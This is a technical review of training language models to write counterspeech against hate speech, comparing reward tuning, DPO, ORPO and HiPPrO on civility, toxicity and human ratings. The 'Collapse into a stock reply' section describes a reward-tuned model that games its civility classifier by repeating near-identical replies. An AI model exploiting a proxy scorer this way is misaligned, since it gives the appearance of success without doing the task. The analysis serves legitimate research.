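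As an invented example, suppose people write gentle and sharp replies equally often. Civil threads follow 28% of the gentle replies and 22% of the sharp ones, or 25% overall. Gentle replies then make up (0.5 × 28%) / 25% = 56% of the successful ones. A model that imitates the successful replies perfectly is therefore gentle 56% of the time, and its success rate is 0.56 × 28% + 0.44 × 22% = 25.4%. Always being gentle would give 28%, so imitation achieves only about an eighth of the possible gain. Reward tuning with an accurate scorer could achieve much more, because it can keep making gentle replies more probable.

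Luck alone can't explain why the tuned model scored below the plain prompt, because Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never does worse than the behaviour that produced them. But the successes in this experiment came from Reddit users rather than Llama, so tuning made the model's replies more like theirs. The fair comparison is therefore with ordinary Reddit replies, whose score the paper doesn't report. The tuned model may be slightly better than the average Reddit user but worse than it was before tuning.

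A model tuned on randomly chosen Reddit counterspeech would show how much selecting replies by outcome contributed. The nearest available comparison suggests this selection contributed little. The model tuned on replies that were followed by civil threads scored 18% for civility, and the model tuned on replies after which the hateful commenter returned without hate scored 19%. Both scored 35% for reentry.

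Some successful replies are rude. In the 2023 study, Yu and colleagues read 200 of their classifier's errors and found that 18% involved an uncivil reply followed by a civil thread. A model that imitates these replies also learns the rudeness, even if the thread stayed civil in spite of it.

Imitation can also be inexact. The classifier predicted civil threads after 27% of the human replies in Benchmark-Reddit, but after only 11% of those from the model tuned on such replies. The model's vocabulary was much less varied than the humans', so it may have relied on a few common phrases that the classifier rates badly.

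### Human raters disagree with the classifier

Two graduate assistants rated 50 replies from each of three systems without knowing which system had written them. They judged whether each reply suited the conversation, whether it was relevant to the hateful comment, and whether it was likely to stop the hate and encourage constructive talk.

| System | Predicted civil thread | Rated effective | Suitable | Relevant |
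|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility prompt, best of ten | 86% | 54% | 50% | 88% |
| Likelihood tuning on CONAN | 23% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Reward tuning for civility | 77% | 72% | 74% | 76% |

Effectiveness was lowest for the system with the best predictions and highest for the one with the worst. With 50 replies per system, the difference between 54% and 80% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 72% and 80% is only four replies and could easily be due to chance.

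The format of the replies explains much of the prompt's low rating. Many were essays, letters or invented conversations between several users, which few people would post under a hateful comment. One opened with a title and an introduction addressed to "fellow Redditors". A length limit or a better prompt might fix this, so the ratings don't show that selection by outcome produces weak content. However, the classifier did not penalise a format that the raters found clearly unsuitable, perhaps because the Reddit replies it was trained on included few essays.

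The effectiveness ratings are not very reliable. The two raters agreed on only 64% of the replies before discussing their differences. They would have agreed on 57% by chance if each had rated about 69% of the replies effective, which is the average in the final ratings. They also did not rate the model tuned on successful Reddit replies, so the 18% figure has not been checked against human judgment.

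### Collapse into a stock reply

Hong and colleagues also tried reward tuning on a model already likelihood-tuned on Benchmark-Reddit, hoping to combine the style of the human replies with better outcomes. Tuning for civility raised the share of threads predicted to be civil from 11% to 30%, but this was far below the 77% they got by starting from the original Llama.

The model probably went wrong by giving nearly the same stock answer to everyone. The paper doesn't print these replies, but their diversity was very low. The number of different words in all the replies, divided by the total number of words, was 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.09 for the human replies. If the replies averaged 15 words, the model used fewer than about 210 different words in 2,843 replies. It also used no words that were absent from the human replies, whereas the reward-tuned version of the original Llama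 used 5,575 such words.

The counts in the appendix imply that training raised the average reward from 0.49 to 1.28 points out of 2. Predictions of high incivility fell from 62% of replies to 2%, and predictions of medium incivility rose from 27% to 67%. Since medium usually means that nobody answered, the model may have learned to write a reply that the classifier associates with no response.

The KL penalty was meant to prevent this kind of drift. Always giving a reply that the frozen copy gives once in 1,000 times produces a KL divergence of log(1,000) = 6.9, which is a penalty of 0.69 at the initial weight of 0.1. The average reward rose by 0.79, which would have outweighed even that penalty. The penalty is smaller still when a model that already repeats itself settles on one of its usual phrases. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues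 that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

The starting point for reward tuning probably mattered too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model preserved a median of 94% of its diversity, while versions of the same model that began with supervised tuning lost more. The Benchmark-Reddit model had also lost much of its diversity before reward tuning, with a score of 0.03.

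An ordinary quality check would have missed the problem. Hong and colleagues scored each text for grammar, focus and lack of repetition within the text, and the collapsed model got 0.80, against 0.74 for the human replies. The version tuned for reentry, which was almost as repetitive, got 0.87, the highest score of any system. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that a repeated answer can be good every time it appears, so only a measure that compares answers with one another reveals the repetition. Users of a social network would quickly notice an identical reply under thousands of posts, and it would look like spam.

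### Toxicity was not scored

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a toxicity score for any of these systems. The closest measure is the raters' judgement of suitability, which partly concerns whether a reply follows the platform's rules of civil conduct. The experiment therefore can't show whether training for civil threads makes replies less toxic, or whether raters found harsher replies more effective.

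In the 2023 study that supplied the classifier's data, words expressing anger, disgust and hatred were more common in replies followed by uncivil threads, and positive words were more common in replies followed by civil ones. A reward based on this pattern probably discourages hostile language. But negations, quotations from the hateful comment, the word "you" and the names of national or religious groups also appeared more often before uncivil threads. A direct rebuttal needs several of these, so a model could score higher on predicted civility by disputing less and writing blander replies.

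Two replies that Hong and colleagues print as good examples illustrate the difference. One post claimed that women would probably never be the audience for video games, and a likelihood-tuned model disputed this bluntly, saying that anyone who believes it is "living in a fantasy world". The reward-tuned model answered a different post, a crude insult with no claim to rebut, with a general appeal for respect and a reminder that offensive language can hurt people. That may have been the best available answer. Counting negations and group names in the replies before and after reward tuning would show whether the model had also stopped disputing claims in posts that made them.

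## Preference tuning towards human-written replies: DPO and HiPPrO

Hong and Blanco's team used a classifier to reward models for civility, so the models could be no better than that classifier. Preference tuning doesn't need a scorer, but someone has to decide which reply in each pair is better. Two teams working on counterspeech treated the human-written reply as the chosen one and a language model's text as the rejected one, without asking anyone to compare them. The chosen reply therefore isn't necessarily more polite or better argued.

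### Rejecting sentences that support the hate

*Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared likelihood tuning with DPO for a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data. The data paired hateful messages from MultiCONAN with new replies in English, Basque, Italian and Spanish. Each language had 396 training pairs and 100 test pairs, each with five sentences of background knowledge.

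The chosen text in each pair opposes a hateful message. For the rejected text, the team asked GPT-4o to write one or two sentences supporting that message. A model already tuned on counterspeech should seldom endorse hate, so these pairs mostly discourage something it rarely does. The DPO loss can still fall, because it starts at 0.69 for every pair, however improbable the rejected text already is. If $\beta$ is 0.1, making that text a thousand times less probable lowers the loss to 0.41, but people reading the model's replies wouldn't notice the difference. They would be more likely to notice side effects, such as a change in length or in how the model uses the background sentences.

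The team started from two versions of Llama 3, a base model and an "instruct" model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. After likelihood tuning, they applied DPO to both. It improved the base model somewhat but seemed to make the instruct model worse, so they submitted only the base model's DPO version. In the table, ROUGE-L and BLEU measure word overlap with the reference reply, BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and JudgeLM is a language model used as a judge.

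| Language | Model | JudgeLM | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Base, likelihood | 965.5 | 48.3 | 40.1 | 81.0 | 30.4 |
| | Instruct, likelihood | 990.0 | 51.6 | 42.1 | 82.3 | 30.9 |
| | Base, DPO | 1,191.0 | 51.8 | 40.3 | 82.6 | 43.0 |
| Basque | Base, likelihood | 1,107.5 | 25.6 | 13.3 | 74.6 | 24.8 |
| | Instruct, likelihood | 1,158.0 | 27.6 | 13.5 | 75.7 | 24.5 |
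| | Base, DPO | 1,145.0 | 30.9 | 17.6 | 76.2 | 29.6 |
| Italian | Base, likelihood | 830.0 | 42.6 | 30.8 | 79.7 | 32.0 |
| | Instruct, likelihood | 905.5 | 45.4 | 33.7 | 80.8 | 33.5 |
| | Base, DPO | 1,004.0 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 81.3 | 40.7 |
| Spanish | Base, likelihood | 894.5 | 45.6 | 34.5 | 80.6 | 35.1 |
| | Instruct, likelihood | 845.0 | 46.7 | 33.6 | 81.2 | 33.4 |
| | Base, DPO | 873.0 | 45.3 | 33.4 | 80.5 | 43.8 |

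Wadhwa and colleagues write that the DPO model did best on every metric, but this is true only in Italian. The comparison that isolates DPO is between the two base models. There DPO raised all four quality scores in English, Basque and Italian and lowered all four in Spanish, though some of the differences are tiny for a test of 100 messages. (The abstract says that the team trained only in English. However, the prompt printed in the paper is for the Basque data, and the 1,500 training lines it mentions are roughly the total for all four languages. It is therefore unclear whether the results show any transfer between languages.)

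Model judges often favour longer answers, and DPO made the English replies about 40% longer, which may explain some of the rise in the JudgeLM score. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish replies also grew, by a quarter, but their score fell.

One test message was "Jews are less than animals". The likelihood-tuned base model generated a reply saying that every religion upholds the equal dignity of human beings, and that humanity must learn the futility of defining a supreme entity. Both statements came almost word for word from the background sentences. The DPO version's reply opened the same way, followed by "Are you saying that you are not aware of it" and the same phrase about the supreme entity. Wadhwa and colleagues call this reply more assertive and a stronger rebuttal. It is more confrontational, but it contains no new argument and the question barely makes sense.

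In the paper's other example, the likelihood-tuned model answered an attack on Muslims by saying that a violent minority does not make all Muslims guilty. The DPO model answered that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims", which the paper presents as the better reply. The background sentences only quoted Muslims who said that members of ISIS are not *true* Muslims, so the model had turned a religious judgement into a false factual claim.

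The team did not measure toxicity or ask people to rate the replies. The two examples suggest that DPO made the model blunter, but they can't show whether this was typical or whether it raised toxicity.

### HiPPrO: the model's own replies as the bad examples

Kumar and colleagues did measure toxicity. They built HiPPrO on IntentCONANv2, the dataset also used for CoARL, after five annotators had labelled each of its 13,973 replies with an emotion: anger, disgust, joy, sadness or surprise. They named the labelled dataset MultiCONAN, a name it shares with an older, different dataset. Users of HiPPrO request both a strategy and an emotion, such as denunciation and disgust.

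The first phase is likelihood tuning, in which the team froze FLAN-T5 and trained only prefixes, small sets of vectors that each layer processes like extra input words. They trained one prefix for the strategy, then froze it and trained another for the emotion. With three vectors per prefix, training adjusts 589,824 parameters, or about 0.005% of the model.

The next phase is preference tuning with ORPO, in which the chosen reply is the human-written one and the rejected reply is one the model generated after the initial phase for the same message, strategy and emotion. The team also tried DPO in place of ORPO, and longer prefixes without preference tuning. In the table, "emotion match" is a classifier's score for whether a reply expresses the requested emotion. The last column gives the paper's p-value for the difference in toxicity from the ORPO version.

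| Version | ROUGE-1 | Emotion match | Toxicity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three vectors, likelihood only | 0.272 | 0.705 | 0.111 | 0.929 |
| Three vectors, then ORPO | 0.273 | 0.706 | 0.087 | |
| Three vectors, then DPO | 0.272 | 0.685 | 0.089 | 0.995 |
| Five vectors, likelihood only | 0.275 | 0.656 | 0.096 | 0.137 |
| Seven vectors, likelihood only | 0.273 | 0.643 | 0.084 | 0.418 |
| Ten vectors, likelihood only | 0.271 | 0.630 | 0.077 | 0.098 |

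ORPO lowered toxicity by about a fifth, from 0.111 to 0.087, and hardly changed anything else. DPO did almost as well without ORPO's likelihood term, which suggests that contrasting human replies with the model's own was enough and that the extra training on human replies added little.

The p-values don't fit this account. The gap of 0.010 between ORPO and the ten-vector version has a p-value of 0.098, but the larger gap of 0.024 between ORPO and no ORPO has a p-value of 0.929. On the same test messages, with similarly spread scores, a larger gap should produce a smaller p-value. The figures for the five-vector and ten-vector versions imply a standard error of about 0.006, so a gap of 0.024 would be four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the toxicity score of 0.111 or the p-value of 0.929 is probably a mistake. If the toxicity score is wrong, ORPO left toxicity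 practically unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues take the lack of significant differences as evidence that HiPPrO is robust to changes in its design. They also say that ORPO notably reduces toxicity, and it is hard to see how both claims can be right.

Even if the 0.111 is correct, two of the longer prefixes, without any preference tuning, reached lower toxicity than ORPO. They may be less toxic because they ignore the requested emotion more often. About half of the test requests are for anger or disgust, and across the four likelihood-only versions, toxicity falls as emotion match falls. ORPO kept the emotion match where it was. A method that preserved the requested anger and still removed a fifth of the toxicity would be useful, so it matters whether the 0.111 is correct.

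The base model mattered far more than the objective. With ordinary prefix tuning on the same data, Llama 3.1 had a toxicity of 0.605, Mistral 0.645 and GPT-2 XL 0.837. Firm wording probably doesn't explain scores this high, and these models may have been repeating or continuing the hateful messages. Two DeepSeek models scored only about 0.02 because they had hardly learned the task, as shown by their very low similarity to the reference replies (0.14 and 0.18, against 0.57 for HiPPrO).

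### HiPPrO against CoARL and the GPT models

The paper reports no argument quality score for any system, so it can't show whether ORPO made arguments stronger or weaker. It also doesn't mention a conflict between toxicity and argument quality. The only trade-off it discusses is between relevance to the hateful message and similarity to the reference reply.

HiPPrO's toxicity score was 0.087, far below the 0.258 that the HiPPrO paper reports for CoARL. The least toxic comparison system scored only about 0.001, based on the gap in the results table. GPT-3.5 was significantly less toxic than HiPPrO when prompted without examples and significantly more toxic when prompted with them. One likely reason is that only the prompt without examples told the model to avoid toxic or inflammatory language. In the CoARL paper, where both prompts asked for replies free of rudeness, GPT-3.5 with examples scored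 0.043. The requests for anger and disgust, which are new in the HiPPrO paper, may also have raised GPT-3.5's toxicity.

For the human evaluation, 35 specialists in language technology and social science compared a sample of 30 replies. These are the shares of comparisons that HiPPrO won:

| Opponent | Argumentative effectiveness | Relevance | Grammar and fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoARL | 97% | 93% | 98% |
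| GPT-4, few-shot | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 90% | 87% | 87% |

The grammar result is strange because CoARL, which uses the same base model as HiPPrO, won only 32% of such comparisons with GPT-4 in its own evaluation. Tuning half a million parameters did not make FLAN-T5 better than GPT-4 at writing English. Perhaps the raters liked replies that followed the requested strategy and therefore scored them higher on other questions too. A classifier found the requested strategy in 93% of HiPPrO's replies, compared with 55% of GPT-4's when it was prompted without examples. The sample of 30 is also small, regardless of the number of raters.

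The raters did not compare HiPPrO with the version without ORPO, so their preference for HiPPrO is not evidence that preference tuning made its replies more convincing. They also did not rate rudeness.

### Half of the human replies express anger or disgust

If human replies are the model to copy, their tone matters. Joy is the most common label in the dataset, with 4,644 replies, and Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign of its positivity. But 3,770 replies carry the label anger and 3,304 the label disgust. Together that is 7,074 of 13,973, or 51%. The share varies a great deal by strategy:

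| Strategy | Replies | Anger | Disgust | Anger or disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncing | 3,491 | 928 | 1,450 | 68% |
| Questioning | 3,489 | 1,536 | 596 | 61% |
| Informative | 3,499 | 793 | 1,027 | 52% |
| Positive | 3,494 | 513 | 231 | 21% |

These labels probably make the replies sound worse than they are. The guidelines listed aggression and harsh criticism as signs of anger, and contempt or derogatory remarks as signs of disgust. But the paper's example of disgust, "Blaming an entire group for political movements is baseless and harmful," is a firm rebuttal with no insult, as the rules for writing the replies required. The example of joy is a long appeal to celebrate differences and build bridges, and it never disputes the claim it answers.

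Two examples prove little, but the reply lengths are consistent with them. Joyful replies average about 60 tokens, and those labelled with anger or disgust average between 25 and 35. To some extent, the emotion labels may separate short, direct rebuttals from long, bland ones. A system that avoided "angry" examples to reduce toxicity could lose many of its most direct replies.

Both replies in an ORPO preference pair answer the same request, so the preference term does not teach the model to favour anger over joy or joy over anger. When the request is for anger, the pair contrasts an annotator's angry reply with FLAN-T5's attempt at one. The model can learn from this how people express anger when they are not allowed to insult anyone. That would lower toxicity if FLAN-T5's anger is cruder than the annotators', which is plausible, since the original FLAN-T5 had a toxicity of 0.321 in the CoARL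 experiments. The likelihood term trains the model to copy the human replies, including the angry ones.

Toxicity scores for each emotion would test this, but the paper reports only the average and gives no scores for the human replies. Its data and code are public. Cima and colleagues did plot the toxicity scores of their own tuning data, because they worried that conversational examples might pass on a confrontational style.

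### Copying experts can raise the toxicity score

HiPPrO's results depend on how much toxicity likelihood tuning had added for ORPO to remove. Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026), in *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, measured this added toxicity in more recent models. They tested six models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, using 11,651 pairs from CONAN and three related datasets. The replies' average toxicity was 0.046 with no example in the prompt, 0.052 with one example, 0.075 with 20 examples, and 0.098 after fine-tuning on the pairs.

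So toxicity rose with each step towards imitating the human replies. This is surprising, because experts wrote or edited most of this material and raters consider such replies respectful. One possible explanation is that expert replies more often name the targeted group and quote the hateful claim, which classifiers tend to mistake for toxicity. When prompted without examples, the models gave the least varied replies, which tended to be generic. Some were refusals, which score as harmless; the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused about 10% of the time. But the researchers found some of the fine-tuned replies hostile or confrontational when they read them, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

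The human ratings can't settle this, because the 54 participants saw only replies written with one example in the prompt. But they do show that a low average toxicity score can hide many bad replies. Participants judged that 37% of the smallest model's replies supported the hate speech and another 10% were hostile. Its average toxicity was only 0.114, and the paper describes the scores of the smallest models as negligible. (Agreement between raters was weak, but that can't explain such a large difference from the larger models.) A drop of 0.024, like the one attributed to ORPO, could therefore reflect many better replies or almost none.

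Muhammad and colleagues did not try preference tuning, so their experiment shows the problem without testing this remedy.

### Pairs chosen for low toxicity

Wadhwa's pairs differ in stance and HiPPrO's in who wrote them. Training can teach politeness directly by preferring the less toxic text in each pair, as Amini and colleagues did when they tested DPO with an offset. They took sentence openings with toxicity scores above 0.3 from RealToxicityPrompts, had the model continue each one twice, and used a classifier to pick the less toxic continuation.

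On their smaller datasets, ordinary DPO barely worked, while the version with the offset did. The offset changes how much each pair matters. With $g$ as in the DPO loss, and $s$ a score that is higher for less toxic text, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]-\Delta\Big),\qquad \Delta=\log\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$$

At the start of training, $g$ is zero for both texts, and each pair's update to the model is scaled by $\sigma(\Delta)$, which equals $d/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. This weight is 0.47 for a pair whose scores differ by 0.9 and 0.05 for a pair whose scores differ by 0.05. In ordinary DPO, both pairs have a weight of 0.5.

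Two continuations from the same model often have similar scores, and a difference of 0.05 may be only classifier noise. Ordinary DPO treats such a pair the same as one that contrasts an insult with a harmless sentence. Pairs of human and machine replies to hate speech raise the same problem, since many will hardly differ in tone. HiPPrO already had a toxicity classifier, so it could have scored its pairs and added an offset.

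DPO without an offset can work well on other data. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* reports that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with DPO on English pairs cut the share of its continuations that were toxic from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over 17 languages. DPO's weak result in the offset paper is therefore probably due more to that paper's small set of loosely contrasting pairs than to a general fault in DPO.

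*Optimus* (2025), a method for making chatbots less toxic, creates preference pairs with a sharper contrast. It uses a classifier to flag toxic replies in a dataset and produces a "healed" version of each. It then tunes the model on the healed data with a likelihood objective, and afterwards uses DPO to train it to prefer the healed replies to the flagged ones. In counterspeech, a healed reply could keep the facts and the demand and remove only the contempt, which is close to what a researcher would want. But if the classifier flagged some replies only because they quoted hate, healing them would teach the model to stop quoting the claim it is answering.

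### What DPO changes inside a model

What DPO changes in the network partly determines whether it removes only insults or also some of the directness that a rebuttal needs. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined these changes in four models after DPO on 24,576 pairs built to contrast in toxicity.

Each layer of these models contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds a particular vector to the model's internal representation of the text, multiplied by the neuron's activation. To find which vectors push towards toxic text, the team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal representations. The probe defines a direction, and each neuron's vector points partly along it or partly against it.

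Lee and colleagues had earlier proposed that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by dampening a few "toxic neurons". To test this, Yang and colleagues took each untuned model and set selected neurons to the average activations they have after DPO. If those neurons were responsible, this change alone should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' continuations of sentence openings chosen to provoke extremely toxic text.

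| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity account for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest comes from small changes to neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, so the reduction is the net effect of many opposing shifts.

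The "four groups" in the table are the neurons that moved away from toxicity, sorted by whether their vector points towards or against toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Neurons that point towards toxicity became less active, and neurons that point against it became more active. Changing all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved about 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. This is strong evidence that DPO's effect is spread across many neurons.

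The team then imitated these shifts without training by adjusting activations as the model generated text. At one setting, Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. However, F1, used here as a rough measure of language quality based on word overlap with Wikipedia sentences, fell from 0.225 to 0.196, whereas DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

In counterspeech, a change this diffuse may affect more than insults. The probe was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, so the "toxic direction" may partly represent group names and quoted slurs. A model that moves away from it may then become less likely to name what it is rebutting. The study's sentence-completion and language-quality tests would not reveal this, but running the same analysis on pairs of firm and insulting replies would show whether it happens.

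### Which reply people choose

None of these pairs came from people choosing between replies to hate speech. *What Makes Good Counterspeech?* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2023) did collect such choices, though not for training. Twenty-nine participants each read 60 hateful tweets, giving 1,740 tweet-participant pairs. With each tweet they saw three replies, one each from GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. GPT-2 and GPT-3 filled in a template with the targeted group and the tweet's implied claim, while ChatGPT wrote without a template.

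Participants judged quality by whether a reply showed an understanding of the hateful tweet and named the right group. They judged effectiveness by whether the reply could make the targets feel better and help other users empathise with them. They picked ChatGPT's reply as their favourite 41% of the time, GPT-3's 35% and GPT-2's 17%, and wanted none of the replies in the remaining 7% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that quality predicted people's preferences and perceived effectiveness did not, but their analysis doesn't really support this. The regression used each participant's ratings of the reply they chose to predict which system had written it. It did not compare that reply with the two the participant rejected. If the conclusion is right, preference tuning on people's choices would teach a model to be accurate and relevant, but not necessarily more effective.

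If people always picked the reply they thought most effective, the chosen replies from all three systems would have high effectiveness ratings, and the regression would find little or no link between effectiveness and the choice of system. The researchers did find little or no link, so their result is consistent both with effectiveness fully determining people's choices and with it having no effect on them.

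One of the quality results shows the same problem. Naming the right group appears to count strongly against choosing ChatGPT (a coefficient of −1.645, p < 0.001) and in favour of choosing GPT-3 (1.083, p = 0.001). These coefficients largely describe how the systems differ rather than what people prefer, because ChatGPT named the right group in only 63% of cases, against 84% for GPT-2 and 91% for GPT-3. The researchers have ratings for all three replies to every tweet, so a model that compares the replies within each tweet could answer the original question.

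Fifteen participants also explained their choices. One complaint was that all the replies to the most hateful tweets were "too soft", and one reason for choosing ChatGPT was a "clear and sharp comment denouncing hate speech". Some people evidently want forceful replies, and preference pairs built from their choices might teach a model to write them. The survey had no question about whether replies were rude, so it can't show whether these people would accept an insult.

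## Llama 2 tuned on Reddit conversations: toxicity and perceived persuasiveness

Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Cima and colleagues measured both toxicity and perceived persuasiveness. They scored the toxicity of replies from six versions of Llama 2, five of them tuned on different text, and asked almost 4,800 people how persuasive a sample of the replies seemed. The tuned models' replies were more toxic, and people rated them as less persuasive. This is weaker evidence against a trade-off between low toxicity and persuasiveness than it seems, because the raters never saw a reply that scored as toxic.

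### Six models and six prompts

The team collected comments from five Reddit forums about US politics. They kept those with a Perspective score of at least 0.5 and at least two earlier messages in the thread, and dropped those whose authors had written too little to profile. This left 128 comments, 85 of them from the general forum r/politics. The comments contain obscenity and insults more often than attacks on a group. One reads, "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha." In the prompt, the team nevertheless told the model that it was a moderator who had come across hate speech, and asked for a brief and respectful reply.

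The starting model was a version of Llama-2-13B that already followed instructions. Its developer, Furman, in *Llama-2-13B-Instruct-v0.2*, lists three general instruction datasets as its training data and mentions no safety training. "Untuned" here therefore means only that the model had no further tuning for this task. The team made five tuned versions with likelihood tuning, using combinations of three datasets:

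- 500 pairs of hateful messages and replies from MultiCONAN
- 2,974 pairs from Benchmark-Reddit, the crowdworkers' interventions that Hong and colleagues also used
- about 7,500 comments and replies from the five political forums, which are ordinary conversation and not counterspeech (an appendix puts the number at about 5,000)

One version was trained on MultiCONAN alone, one on Benchmark-Reddit alone, and one on both. The other two were trained on MultiCONAN and the political threads, one with Benchmark-Reddit and one without.

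Each of the six models answered all 128 toxic comments under six prompts, making 36 configurations and 4,608 replies. The simplest prompt contained only the toxic comment. The others added earlier messages from the thread, ten of the commenter's past comments, a machine-written summary of the commenter, or the thread together with either the past comments or the summary.

The six models may not all have had the same starting point. *LLaMA-2-13b-chat_CounterSpeech_Mu*, the card that Cima, Miaschi and colleagues published for one tuned model, lists Meta's own chat model as the base, not Furman's. If that is right, the comparison of tuned with untuned models also compares two different base models. But the card may be wrong, since its title belongs to another of the tuned versions.

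### How often the replies were toxic

The team chose seven configurations for people to rate. The table shows how their replies scored. "History" means the author's past comments, and an "unframed" reply does not read like a moderator's intervention.

| Tuned on | Added to the prompt | Average toxicity | Above 0.5 | Unframed | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.050 | 0% | 0% | 56 |
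| Nothing | Thread | 0.040 | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| Nothing | Thread and history | 0.063 | 0% | 0% | 74 |
| MultiCONAN, political threads | Nothing | 0.176 | 13.3% | 80.5% | 19 |
| MultiCONAN, political threads | Thread and history | 0.144 | 8.6% | 90.6% | 17 |
| Benchmark-Reddit | History | 0.172 | 5.5% | 35.9% | 12 |
| MultiCONAN, Benchmark-Reddit | History | 0.127 | 3.1% | 65.6% | 14 |

No untuned configuration produced a reply scoring above 0.5, and the highest score was 0.43. The tuned ones produced between 4 and 17 such replies out of 128. Zero out of 128 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so the 3.1% in the last row is not clearly different from the rate for any single untuned configuration. These counts also depend on the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's suggested thresholds were validated only for particular datasets and tasks, and that researchers often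 choose one without reporting why. But the average scores, which need no threshold, also separate the tuned models from the untuned ones.

The political threads had the clearest effect. With only the toxic comment in the prompt, the model tuned on MultiCONAN gave 1 toxic reply out of 128, and the model also tuned on the political threads gave 17. Across the whole experiment, Cima and colleagues estimate that adding the threads multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7, which would raise a 2% rate to about 9%.

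The toxicity in the tuned model's replies probably comes from its training data. Of the pairs from the political threads, 19.36% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 4.95% in MultiCONAN and 1.46% in Benchmark-Reddit. About 18% of the combined MultiCONAN and political data was therefore toxic, while 13.3% of the tuned model's replies were. This is roughly as expected, since likelihood tuning trains a model to reproduce the tone of its examples.

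The model tuned on Benchmark-Reddit alone gave toxic replies 5.5% of the time when the prompt included the author's history. That is almost four times the share in its training data, so copying does not explain the toxicity. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps tuning on a narrow task weakened behaviors that the model had learned from its instruction data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that Mistral's responses also became more toxic on average after tuning on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. The average for Llama changed much less, so the effect depends on the model.

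A reply could be toxic without forcefully opposing the comment it answered. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, quotes a comment about children "that we accidentally forgot to murder". The model tuned on MultiCONAN and political threads answered that the children would otherwise "grow up to be adults who will vote for democrats", joining in the joke instead of opposing it. If many of the toxic replies are like this, the extra toxicity came with less counterspeech rather than stronger counterspeech.

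### Two regressions that blame different datasets

The 2026 paper contains two statistical models of toxicity, and they disagree about which dataset did the most harm. A logistic regression estimates the odds that a reply scores above 0.5. It is the source of the 4.7, and the paper concludes from it that the political threads alone drive toxicity. A beta regression, designed for quantities between 0 and 1, estimates the average score instead:

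$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=b_0+\sum_j b_j z_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}z_j z_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected toxicity score, and $z_j$ is 1 if a configuration uses ingredient $j$ (a dataset or an addition to the prompt) and 0 if it doesn't. The $b_{jk}$ terms allow two ingredients to have a different effect together than separately, and the paper includes 15 of these pairs. The coefficient is +1.030 for Benchmark-Reddit and +0.569 for the political threads.

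For the model tuned on MultiCONAN, with nothing added to the prompt, the sum is −1.996 + 0.015 = −1.981, giving a score of 0.12. Adding Benchmark-Reddit raises the sum to −0.951 and the score to 0.28. Adding the political threads instead gives −1.412 and 0.20. By this measure, Benchmark-Reddit did more harm than the political threads, even though hardly any of its replies are toxic, compared with a fifth of those in the political threads.

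Part of the difference disappears when the prompt contains more context, because the interaction terms for Benchmark-Reddit with the author's history (−0.673) and summary (−0.720) are large and negative. The published scores can also be averaged over all six prompts:

| Tuned on | Toxicity with nothing added | Average over six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| MultiCONAN | 0.119 | 0.099 |
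| MultiCONAN, political threads | 0.176 | 0.161 |
| MultiCONAN, Benchmark-Reddit | 0.285 | 0.171 |
| All three | 0.315 | 0.184 |

The two datasets raised average toxicity by similar amounts, but the scores are spread differently. The Benchmark-Reddit model with history and the political model without context have almost the same average, 0.172 and 0.176, but 7 of the Benchmark-Reddit model's replies scored above 0.5, compared with 17 of the political model's. Benchmark-Reddit seems to produce many middling scores, while the political threads produce more high ones. The claim that political threads alone drive toxicity holds for replies scoring above 0.5 but not for toxicity in general.

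The middling scores could be partly measurement error. In their interventions, crowdworkers often tell someone not to use a particular word, and a model that learns to do this may repeat the word. Perspective doesn't distinguish mentioning an insult from using it, so such a reply might score 0.3 without being rude to anybody. The paper doesn't test this.

The published average score of 0.142 for the model tuned on Benchmark-Reddit alone, with nothing added to the prompt, is probably wrong. The beta regression's coefficients imply a score of 0.28 for that configuration, while they reproduce the other 35 published averages to within about 0.02. The comparison above doesn't use that configuration.

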